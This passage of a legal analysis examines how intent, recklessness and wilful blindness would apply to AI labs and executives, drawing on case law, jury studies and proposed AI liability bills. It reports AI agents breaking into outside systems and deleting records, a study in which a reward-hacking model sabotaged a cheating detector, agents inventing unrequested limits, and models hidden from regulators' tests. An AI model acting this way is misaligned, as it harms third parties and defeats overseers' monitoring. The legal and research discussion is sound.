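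The bank had objected that this would convict a company of a deliberate crime when it had only run a poor communications network. The objection is serious because two employees who each know half of something may both be entirely innocent. The judge had partly met it by requiring the jury to find, in addition to knowledge, either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

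The case was also a weak test of the doctrine. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed her, it didn't need to combine what different employees knew. Diamantis reports that few courts outside the First Circuit have adopted the doctrine. A law-firm article on Mondaq cites a 2009 tobacco case in which a federal appeals court in Washington held that a company's guilt depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees".

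Collective knowledge would matter most for an AI lab whose warnings never reached its leaders. At OpenAI, for instance, the leaders who handled the July 2026 break-in had not learned about the message board that an internal team noticed in May. Under the Boston instruction, the company knew what both groups knew. But recklessness also requires somebody to disregard the risk, and combining what different employees knew doesn't show that anyone did. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that a lab with no way of getting warnings to the people who approve its tests was flagrantly indifferent.

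### England's senior managers

English courts traditionally attributed a state of mind to a company only if it belonged to someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind and will", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains. In 1971 the House of Lords held that the manager of a Tesco supermarket, who had failed to notice that the shop had run out of cut-price washing powder, was too junior to represent the company. The rule favoured large companies because their directors rarely handle such matters themselves.

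The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the identification doctrine for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes, but not for computer misuse. From December 2023, a company was guilty if a senior manager committed one of the listed offences while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June, extended this rule to every criminal offence. The extended rule also applies to some foreign companies, according to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). This matters because most frontier developers are American.

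Whether someone is a senior manager depends on the work they do. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the test covers people who play a significant role in decisions about how the organisation runs all or a substantial part of its activities, or who actually manage those activities. The chief executive in the example plainly qualifies. The safety lead might, especially if she can stop a training run. The junior engineer almost certainly doesn't. Clifford Chance's *Further changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) concludes that a junior employee who supplies investigators with technical information would not be a senior manager.

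The manager must have been acting within their authority, but the company need not have authorised the crime. If the chief executive may approve training runs, it doesn't matter that the board never authorised a reckless one. Having reasonable procedures is no defence, as Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250*, so once the manager's guilt is clear, the company can dispute little except the scope of the manager's authority. A company can be guilty even when it is the victim of its manager's crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). American law would usually excuse the company in that case, because the employee was not trying to benefit it.

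While the bill was before Parliament, barristers at 25 Bedford Row suggested that the extension went too far. It is hard on a company with good controls and one bad manager. But the English rule is still narrower than the American one in one respect, because a senior manager must personally commit the whole offence, including its mental element. Section 250 doesn't let a prosecutor combine one manager's knowledge with another's decision.

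### Executives who neither acted nor knew

A prosecutor may want to convict the head of the company as well as the company. American food and drug law allows this without proof of any mental state. Joseph Dotterweich ran a business that resold manufacturers' medicines under its own label, and some of its shipments were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted him without evidence that he knew about those shipments, though it could not agree on a verdict for the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, five to four, because he stood "in responsible relation to a public danger".

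*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors had written to John Park about conditions in the company's Baltimore warehouse, which had rats, and he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. When the inspectors returned, they found more signs of rodents. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine. It accepted that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation is not guilty. Once he produces some evidence of that, the prosecution must disprove it.

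The responsible corporate officer doctrine has spread little beyond regulatory offences. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that the Supreme Court has largely limited strict criminal liability to offences that protect public welfare and carry modest penalties. For graver crimes, it presumes that a guilty mind is required, as it did in *Staples*. The article on Mondaq adds that, for constitutional reasons, courts have generally refused to let anyone be imprisoned for an employee's crime without some personal blame. The doctrine can still lead to prison, as in 2016, when a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. But the judges pointed to evidence that the executives had been careless.

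Congress could extend the doctrine to AI by making it a misdemeanour to run a lab whose agents damage other people's computers. The chief executive in the example would be guilty even if he had never seen the safety lead's advice, because he had the power to stop the run. But the doctrine would be a very poor basis for the twenty-year or life sentences in the current superintelligence bills, because it punishes people for their position rather than for anything they intended or knew.

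### Treating the agent as an employee

None of these rules helps a prosecutor who has to prove intent when only the AI agent pursued the forbidden result. *Respondeat superior* works well if a person designed the software to break the law. Diamantis describes a case where rival poster sellers on Amazon programmed their pricing software to stop undercutting each other, and the Justice Department brought ordinary price-fixing charges against executives. The doctrine fails if the software finds the illegal method by itself, because there is no guilty employee whose intent can be attributed to the company.

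Diamantis thinks companies have a reason to replace staff with software too early, since they can then avoid liability for the same misconduct. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. He requires both control and benefits because either test alone would cover too many companies.

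That supplies the act, but a court still needs a mental state. Diamantis's *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* proposes comparing the company with one that behaved the same way through people. If a human employee had deleted the university's records to free up space, a jury would readily find that he did it on purpose, so the lab would have intended the damage too. Its written ban on using other people's computers would not protect it from liability, just as Hilton's orders did not protect Hilton.

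Slabe calls the proposal elegant but raises several objections. One is that the quality of a company's safeguards does not affect its guilt. A lab that had cut the internet connection, hired outside testers and followed all their advice would still be guilty of *intentional* damage if the agent escaped. Another is that inferring a mental state requires a pattern of harmful behaviour, which may be expensive and difficult to establish. Slabe would prefer an offence of failing to prevent harm.

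The objection about safeguards is stronger, because the public will take a conviction for intentional damage to mean that someone at the lab wanted the damage. Proof may be easier than Slabe fears when an agent writes down its reasoning as it works, as OpenAI's agents did. But the comparison with a human will sometimes be awkward. The Mondaq article describes a hypothetical trading firm whose agent learned from an out-of-date copy of the federal statutes and concluded that a banned trading tactic was legal. A human trader who made that mistake would have known what he was doing but not that it was illegal, so under Diamantis's approach the firm might be guilty of an offence that requires knowledge but not of one that requires wilfulness.

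### Intent as a tool

Gervais and Nay agree that the law can treat an AI's conduct as intentional, but not in order to convict anyone. They argue that legal intent has always been a practical way of deciding who is responsible, rather than a description of what someone was thinking. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and behaviour had looked serious.

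They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional:

- how far it chose its own methods
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was

The agent in the example would score highly on the first two factors. But they expect the answer to vary between areas of law, so the university might rely on the agent's apparent intent in a civil claim while a criminal court ignored it. That restriction is sensible because one of the factors makes it easier to find intent when nobody can explain what the system did, which would be hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt.

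For criminal law, Gervais and Nay ask whether the people who decided to use the AI system were reckless. To test how agents behave, they asked one to build server software while they sabotaged its work with missing files, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different goal, and it nearly always tried a new method instead of repeating one that had failed. In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence and invented budget limits that their instructions had not mentioned. Gervais and Nay conclude that developers can no longer plausibly claim to be surprised by such behaviour, and that a developer who refuses to test for it may be wilfully blind.

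The experiments are decent evidence of what a well-informed developer *should* know, but much weaker evidence of what a particular manager did know, which is what recklessness requires. Persistence at a lawful programming task is also quite different from breaking into a university.

### Who is guilty of deleting the records?

| Defendant | Intentional damage | Reckless damage |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
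| Safety lead | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless she had a duty to stop the run |
| Junior engineer | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| The lab, under present American or English law | Not guilty | Guilty if the chief executive is |
| The lab, under Diamantis's proposal | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| The lab, under Gervais and Nay's approach | Not guilty | Guilty if the chief executive is |

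None of the three people wanted the damage or thought it virtually certain, so none of them committed an offence that requires intent. Under Diamantis's proposal, the lab could still be guilty of an intentional crime, even though no person intended it. *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a paper on corporate law, suggests that AI may eventually push the law in this direction, towards holding companies responsible with little regard to their managers' personal fault.

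Recklessness separates the three much better. The chief executive knew about the risk and could easily have reduced it by cutting off the agent's internet access. A product launch is a poor reason for refusing to do so. His lawyer's best argument would be that the advice described a general tendency to break rules, not a substantial risk of this kind of damage.

The safety lead understood the danger better than the man who chose to take the risk, but she didn't make that choice herself. Criminal law seldom punishes people for failing to prevent someone else's act unless they have a legal duty to prevent it. Her position would be worse if company policy gave her a veto that she decided not to use, or if she objected to the run and then helped set it up without the precaution she had asked for.

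The junior engineer started the run, and he had seen the agent try the password, so a prosecutor could argue that he was aware of the risk. But he had reported it, and he could reasonably expect somebody senior to deal with it. To find him reckless under the Model Penal Code, a jury would have to decide that his conduct was a gross deviation from that of a law-abiding person in his situation, which seems unlikely. If he had hidden the test result to avoid delaying the launch, he would be in real danger of conviction, and in America the lab would be too.

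Now suppose the chief executive never opened the safety lead's message. He is then careless at most, unless he left it unread because he suspected what it contained. In England, the lab is probably not guilty of recklessness, since no senior manager knew about the risk and chose to take it. Some American courts would let a prosecutor combine what the engineer and the safety lead knew, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the lab was indifferent to their warnings. Only Diamantis's proposal would give the same result as before, because it depends on what the agent did and not on who read the message.

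## Proving intent and awareness in AI research

Few defendants admit to a guilty state of mind. If a prosecutor accuses an AI company's chief executive of deliberately leaving a safety lead's message unopened, he can reply that he gets three hundred messages a day. The jury must then work out what he was thinking from everything else he said and did. Just Security notes that American prosecutors can use such circumstantial evidence, as well as direct evidence, to prove a mental state.

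Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, an English jury may infer that a defendant intended the natural result of his actions, but it doesn't have to, and it must consider all the evidence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an instruction that "the law presumes" such an intention, because jurors might have thought the defendant had to disprove it.

### Warnings, business plans and deleted files

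In January 2001, two large dogs killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of her apartment building in San Francisco. Marjorie Knoller, who was walking them, had not wanted anyone to die. But people had told her the dogs had killed livestock, and Just Security counts about thirty earlier occasions when they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. She admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold them, yet she walked them through the building without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. After years of appeals about how much danger she had to be aware of, a judge reinstated the verdict in 2008.

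Evidence that a company knew about dangers in an earlier product isn't always admissible in a case about a later one. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died when their Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew the design was dangerous and chose to save money. The trial judge excluded many of the company's documents because they concerned earlier model years, and the jury acquitted Ford in 1980. An AI developer's lawyers would raise the same objection to test results from an earlier model, though the objection would be weaker if the company had built the new model from the old one.

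Business plans can be evidence of intent. Staff at Backpage, an American website full of advertisements for prostitution, edited them to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. Prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs, alleging that it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and the drug-enforcement agents who dealt with it regularly had never told it to stop. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to millions of people is much more like FedEx. It would become more like Backpage if it noticed that fraudsters liked the model and trained the next version to suit them.

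Concealment is often more damaging evidence than anything a company writes down. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. Employees deleted thousands of documents as American regulators pursued the company in 2015, and it pleaded guilty two years later. A lab that trained a model to hide an ability from a regulator's test would leave similar proof. Ordinary secrecy proves much less, because a lab has good reason to keep information such as a working method for making nerve gas out of its public reports.

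### What an AI company's own papers can prove

AI companies write down a remarkable amount about what they want and what they fear. A prosecutor would need to sort this material by the state of mind it supports:

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A public goal of building superintelligence | Intent to build it | Any wish to harm people |
| Risk estimates and warnings to investors | Awareness that the technology is dangerous | Awareness that a particular model was dangerous |
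| Test results and safety reports | Awareness of what a particular model could do | Who read them, and when |
| Training data and reward settings | Intent to give the model a certain skill | What the skill was for |
| Internal warnings and the replies to them | What the recipient knew on that date | Whether the warning was right |
| Budgets and staffing | How seriously managers took a risk | Whether more money would have helped |
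| Deleted or falsified records | Awareness of something worth hiding | What exactly it was |

A company's publicly stated goals are the easiest evidence of intent to find. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an article for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour write that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have publicly stated that they are building superintelligence. They accuse Anthropic of using euphemisms such as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If a statute banned superintelligence, a prosecutor would have to show that such a "country of geniuses" met the statutory definition. Defence lawyers could also reply that chief executives exaggerate to attract investors. Design documents and chip orders would show whether a company was really trying to build superintelligence.

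In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". None of them could now credibly tell a jury that they were unaware of the danger. But by signing, they also publicly asked for help with it, so their signatures are very weak evidence that they wanted anyone to die.

General warnings have limits even as evidence of awareness. Just Security argues that prosecutors would need proof that a developer ignored specific, credible warnings like the ones Knoller received. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction covers a decade of future systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he also judged current models to be low-risk, so his testimony might help Anthropic's defense if it faced charges over a current model. Warnings in a prospectus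 are weaker still, because securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

Spending can show whether managers acted on what they said. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The next year Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never received it. If the report is true, the promise is evidence that the company's leaders recognised the problem, and the shortfall that they gave it a lower priority than they had claimed. A jury would still need to hear from someone who made the decision, because a shortage of chips would explain the shortfall as well as indifference would.

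### Skills that nobody ordered

Research is harder to judge than fraud, partly because researchers don't always get what they were trying to make. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, only to predict the next word of a text, and found that it could also add two-digit numbers. Dangerous skills can appear the same way, so a developer whose model turns out to be good at designing toxins may truthfully say that no one intended this.

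If a developer's last three models all became better at biology as their general abilities improved, its managers would have little basis for claiming to be surprised when the fourth does too. They may still not intend the improvement, but they are aware that it is likely, which may be enough for recklessness. Training records would help distinguish recklessness from intent. They could show whether a model picked up some chemistry from general text or was repeatedly rewarded by its developers for proposing deadlier molecules, which would suggest intent.

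The same method can also serve opposite purposes. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used an AI program to search for new medicines and penalised any molecule that looked poisonous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, reports that when they reversed this setting to reward toxicity, the program proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The changed setting was nearly all the evidence of intent, and it would have misled an investigator, because the scientists were preparing a conference talk on how new technology might affect chemical weapons. They never made any of the molecules.

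### Building a bad model in order to study it

Some AI safety researchers train models to misbehave so they can learn how bad behaviour arises and whether anyone can detect or remove it.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an example in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program stop early so that it seemed to pass, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts. They also found a fairly simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting,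 it still cheated but largely stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

This work is useful, but the researchers intended to produce a model that cheats and published a record of how they did it, which a prosecutor could present as a confession. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid the capacity to deceive humans. Under the UK bill, an experiment that made a model better at manipulating people could count as work towards superintelligence, however good its purpose.

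An exemption for safety research would cover nearly everyone if it depended on purpose. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company was measuring its models' hacking ability so that it could choose safeguards. Any lab that wants a dangerous capability can say, often sincerely, that it needs to study it. A peaceful purpose also does not always prevent prosecution, as the cases of Thomas Butler and Steven Kurtz showed.

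A better rule would depend on what researchers do and whether they asked permission first. British law already treats animal experiments this way, requiring separate licences for the scientist, the project and the place where the experiment happens. In November 2025 the British government proposed a similar system for AI, in which ministers could authorise developers and child-protection groups to test whether a model can produce images of child abuse. Such a test could be a crime without permission.

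A licence to study misbehaving models could require researchers to register the experiment, use no more capable a model than the question needs, keep it off the internet and never put it in a product. The registered plan would also help prove intent or awareness. If a lab had permission to study a small model that cheats and investigators found a large one connected to customers' accounts, its managers would find it hard to claim that this was the approved experiment. The burden of licensing would fall mostly on students and small groups, who can't wait six months for a licence or employ someone to fill in the forms. A legislature could reduce that burden by exempting experiments on models below a set level of ability, although results from weak models may not hold for strong ones.

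### Choosing not to know

A manager who suspects bad news may prefer not to hear it. Courts deal with this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, and the leading American case on it is Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer.

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for encouraging patent infringement only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, and that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, had copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer patented by SEB, a French company. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check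 whether its design infringed any American patent, without telling him that it was a copy, and he found no infringement. The Court thought this silence towards the lawyer met both conditions for wilful blindness.

The case was civil, but the Supreme Court took the doctrine from criminal law and carefully distinguished it from recklessness. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, a standard the Supreme Court rejected as too loose.

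If the head of a lab is almost sure that a finished model can design a nerve agent and cancels the test that would settle the matter, he is probably wilfully blind. If he thinks the chance is one in five, he isn't, because that is not a high probability. If the lab has never run such tests, a prosecutor would struggle to identify any deliberate action. The doctrine also concerns facts that already exist. These include a trained model's undiscovered capabilities, but not whether next year's training run will produce superintelligence.

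The *Model Penal Code* treats a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it doesn't exist. This exception gives a sincere optimist another way to avoid a finding of knowledge.

### The lab that tests least

The doctrine of wilful blindness leaves a large gap for labs that do not test their models. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have equally dangerous models. Alder tests its model for six weeks and learns that it gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent in one trial out of fifty. Birch sells its model without testing it. If knowingly possessing such a model is a crime, Alder's managers are guilty once they read the test report and keep the model, while Birch's managers have a defence. An offence of recklessness narrows this difference but does not remove it, because prosecutors can use Alder's test records to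 prove awareness, and Birch has no such records.

A lawyer might therefore advise Alder to test less, or to discuss the results by telephone, but that would be poor advice if Alder means to act on what it finds. The results are dangerous mainly to managers who continue despite them. Just Security concludes that being able to show a commitment to assessing risk is among a company's best protections. But Alder can't always fix the problem by stopping, because the test may reveal that a model it sold last year has the same ability. The report then becomes evidence for any customer or victim who wants to sue.

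Compulsory testing is the most direct remedy. If every lab must run a listed set of tests before release, Birch has broken the law by not testing, and nobody needs to prove what its managers suspected. Compulsory testing works less well for dangers that the regulator hasn't thought of. A lab that passes the listed tests may also feel entitled to look no further.

Test results are of little use as evidence of awareness unless someone can prove who saw them. The law could require labs to keep the raw records and a named manager to sign a statement that he has read the findings. American company law already has a similar rule for financial reports. Since 2002, chief executives of public companies have had to certify these reports personally, and one who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison. Under a rule like that, a chief executive who receives three hundred messages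 a day could not approve a training run until he had signed to confirm that he had received the safety lead's advice.

Protected reporting would give Alder a reason to come forward. NASA has collected confidential reports of flying errors since 1976, largely because pilots didn't trust the aviation regulator with them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension. The scheme doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. An equivalent for AI could bar prosecutors from using a promptly filed report against the lab that made it, but still let them prosecute anything the lab did afterwards, so that a lab couldn't protect itself by reporting a model and then releasing it.

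### Two resignations

Former employees can often explain what the documents leave out. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* reported that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

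These are serious accusations from people who were well placed to judge, but as reported they are opinions. "Broken" could mean that managers overruled safety tests every week or that meetings were unpleasant. A court would want dates, names and documents. Robinson might be able to testify about whether anyone removed a worrying result from a safety report before publication, and who ordered it, which would bear directly on what OpenAI's managers knew. He hasn't alleged this in the published accounts, and the word "broken" doesn't imply it.

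American courts can generally admit an employee's writing about his work as evidence against his employer if he wrote it while he still had the job. After he leaves, his public statements are usually hearsay, so he would have to testify. The defence would ask whether he had quarrelled with his manager and whether he had seen the events he described. An email he sent at work before the disputed decision would therefore be much better evidence than an open letter he wrote after leaving.

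Employees also need to be able to speak out without risking financial ruin. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Kelsey Piper exposed them in *Vox*. A California statute in force since January 2026 protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer who discovers such a danger while fixing a server may have to rely on more general laws.

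### How well do people judge guilty minds?

Even with good evidence, somebody has to decide what it proves about the defendant's mind. Psychologists and lawyers have tested how people make that judgment, and some of their results cast doubt on whether the choice between intent and recklessness matters in court.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had caused it intentionally. Of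 those who read about the help, 77% said that he had not helped intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both versions.

A juror who thinks like this might find that an AI executive intended a disaster he had merely foreseen, even where the law requires a conscious aim. But Knobe's chairman was sure of the harm and indifferent to it, while most AI executives describe catastrophe as a possibility and say that it worries them. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), note that an actor's regret can disrupt the tendency to treat foreseen harm as intended. An executive's public worrying may therefore make a juror less likely to find intent, even as it helps prove that he was aware of the risk.

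American juries often have the harder task of telling knowledge from recklessness. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can do this. They wrote 150 three-sentence stories about a man called John who causes some harm, and varied only the sentence about his state of mind. In one story he leaves planks on a bicycle trail, aware of a substantial risk that riders will hit them. The experiments used 1,326 people in all. In the sorting test, 201 people each read thirty stories and matched each story to one of the legal definitions in front of them. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time.

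In *Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with clearer definitions on 96 new people, as part of a follow-up with 1,613 participants.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers, 2011 | Correct answers with clearer definitions, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 81% |
| Knowing | 50% | 53% |
| Reckless | 40% | 47% |
| Negligent | 48% | 63% |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% |

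When John was reckless, people in the original test chose "knowing" 42% of the time and "reckless" 40% of the time. They rarely confused recklessness with purpose. Jurors may therefore be reasonably good at distinguishing a developer who wanted a result from one who risked it, but much worse at distinguishing one who risked it from one who knew it would happen. A ban that required knowledge of a model's dangerous ability might in practice catch managers who had only suspected it.

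When Ginther and colleagues also rewrote the stories so that John realised there was "some risk", instead of thinking the harm "very likely", the rate of correct answers for that version rose from 42% to 70%. Across all five rewritten versions, the rate ranged from 52% to 70%. People seem to recognise recklessness more easily when the risk is modest, which suggests that jurors would be less likely to mistake a developer who foresaw a 10% chance of disaster for one who knew it would happen.

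Better sorting did not change how severely people wanted to punish John. With the clearer definitions, their punishment ratings averaged 4.9 for knowing harm and 4.8 for reckless harm, on a scale from 0 to 9. In 2011, Shen and colleagues found a significant difference in only six of their thirty sets of stories, and in one of those people punished reckless harm more severely than knowing harm. The public apparently doesn't share the law's view that knowing harm is much worse.

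Cases under a ban on a type of AI system would more often depend on awareness of a fact, such as whether the model had a forbidden ability, than on awareness of a harmful result. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports six experiments on knowledge of facts, such as whether a man knew there were drugs in his briefcase. Participants applied the legal categories largely as the *Model Penal Code* assumes, but they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually demands knowledge. *Modeling guilty minds*, a preprint, describes a similar test in which 212 people read about smuggling and inferred from the circumstances what the carrier knew. They treated knowledge as a separate category, not just a very high degree of risk. Of the six details the researchers varied, only an offer of payment independently pushed people towards a harsher category.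 If jurors treat an AI company's revenue in the same way, it could count against the company when they decide what its managers knew.

These participants were not jurors. In the 2011 and 2014 experiments, they read stories that included what John was thinking, which no witness can observe, and they answered alone on a computer, without lawyers, experts or eleven other people to deliberate with. Real trials might produce better judgments because jurors have longer to think, or worse ones because jurors have to infer what the participants were told.

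Replacing jurors with judges might not solve the problem. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave Knobe's story to 36 French judges, of whom 86% called the harm intentional and 11% called the help intentional. They then asked 32 other judges about a mayor who builds a road without caring about the environment. When the animals nearby died, the judges' average agreement that he had harmed the environment intentionally was 5.18 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the animals were only disturbed for a while, it was 3.33. The mayor's state of mind was the same in both versions, so by the law's own logic the scores should have been the same.

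In *Not as Bad as Painted?* (2020), Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues suspected that some judges had seen no real harm in a temporary disturbance to the animals. They wrote four new stories in which someone was plainly hurt in both versions, for example by losing either a tenth of their hearing or all of it. Among 194 German law students and 200 other people, the worse outcome no longer significantly raised the scores for intention. This answers the French result well, but only for moderate differences in harm. The law students rated the severity of the milder outcomes 5.4 out of 7 and that of the worse ones 5.7, a small gap compared with the one between a failed training run and a city without hospitals.

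Blame and punishment seem to rise with the damage. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people judged identical reckless acts more harshly when the harm was severe. Jurors who know that thousands of people died may also find it hard to believe that the danger ever looked small. In a homicide trial, they will inevitably learn of the deaths. But if the charge is that managers started a forbidden training run, the deaths are not part of the offence, and an American judge can exclude evidence of them if its unfair effect on the jury would substantially outweigh its value as proof.

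## Mental states in civil liability and AI regulation

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and badly burned her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that figure in 1981. In a separate case, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over another Pinto fire.

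Outside criminal law, recklessness can be the minimum mental state a claimant must prove, a reason for extra damages, or a factor a regulator weighs when setting a fine. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co., the plaintiff could get compensation without proving a guilty mind. Punitive damages required "malice", and the court held that consciously disregarding other people's safety was enough.

Recklessness can also have a looser meaning. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the US Supreme Court observed that civil law generally calls people reckless if they ignore an unjustifiably high risk that they know about, or that is so obvious they should know about it. By that standard, a lab manager could be reckless even if he never considered that his model might escape.

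### The Illinois shield

A company that carelessly hurts people ordinarily has to compensate them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill known as SB 3444, would have changed that for the largest AI disasters. A developer that had published and followed a safety protocol before releasing a model, and had published a transparency report at the time of release, would have owed compensation for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

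A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing, also had to cause the harm or materially enable it in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through its own conduct, with no meaningful human intervention, if that conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or negligence when committed by a human

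A court would sometimes have had to consider two states of mind. It would first have asked whether a person who behaved as the model did would have committed a crime, and then whether the developer had been reckless. If the model's behaviour would have been innocent in a human, the shield would not have applied, and victims could have sued for ordinary negligence. A developer would therefore have had more protection when its model did something that would be a crime for a human than when it did something that would be innocent.

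The publication requirements were easy to meet. The protocol had to include a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer had to follow its protocol only until release, so it could apparently have stopped monitoring the model once it was released and kept its immunity. It could also have qualified for immunity by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, as long as it had a similar protocol.

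The shield would have protected developers less well if a model escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer can't publish a report "at the time of the frontier model's release" if it never releases the model. The developer would have had to rely on an exception for models that it did not reasonably expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

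### Should careless developers pay?

OpenAI supported SB 3444. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that approaches like this reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told legislators that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" would be worse than a federal framework. The bill would have lapsed if Congress had passed overlapping rules.

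The shield gave developers a reason to publish safety protocols, but California already required the largest developers to publish theirs without offering immunity. Illinois would have made a large concession in exchange for documents that were already public on Californian companies' websites.

A better argument for the shield concerns misuse. If a terrorist uses a general-purpose model to make a weapon, most people would blame the terrorist first, and a developer that feared paying for every such crime might withhold a useful model from everyone. But ordinary negligence law already gives developers some protection, because victims must show that a reasonably careful developer would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the harm. American law also has a precedent for shielding companies whose products the public badly needs. It protects the makers of emergency pandemic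 vaccines from nearly all lawsuits except those for wilful misconduct, but it also set up a fund for people the vaccines seriously injure, and SB 3444 had nothing similar.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports the main objections to the bill. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law does not usually consider state of mind when a company's activities are highly dangerous, and that proving a developer intentionally caused an AI disaster would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic said the bill offered a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

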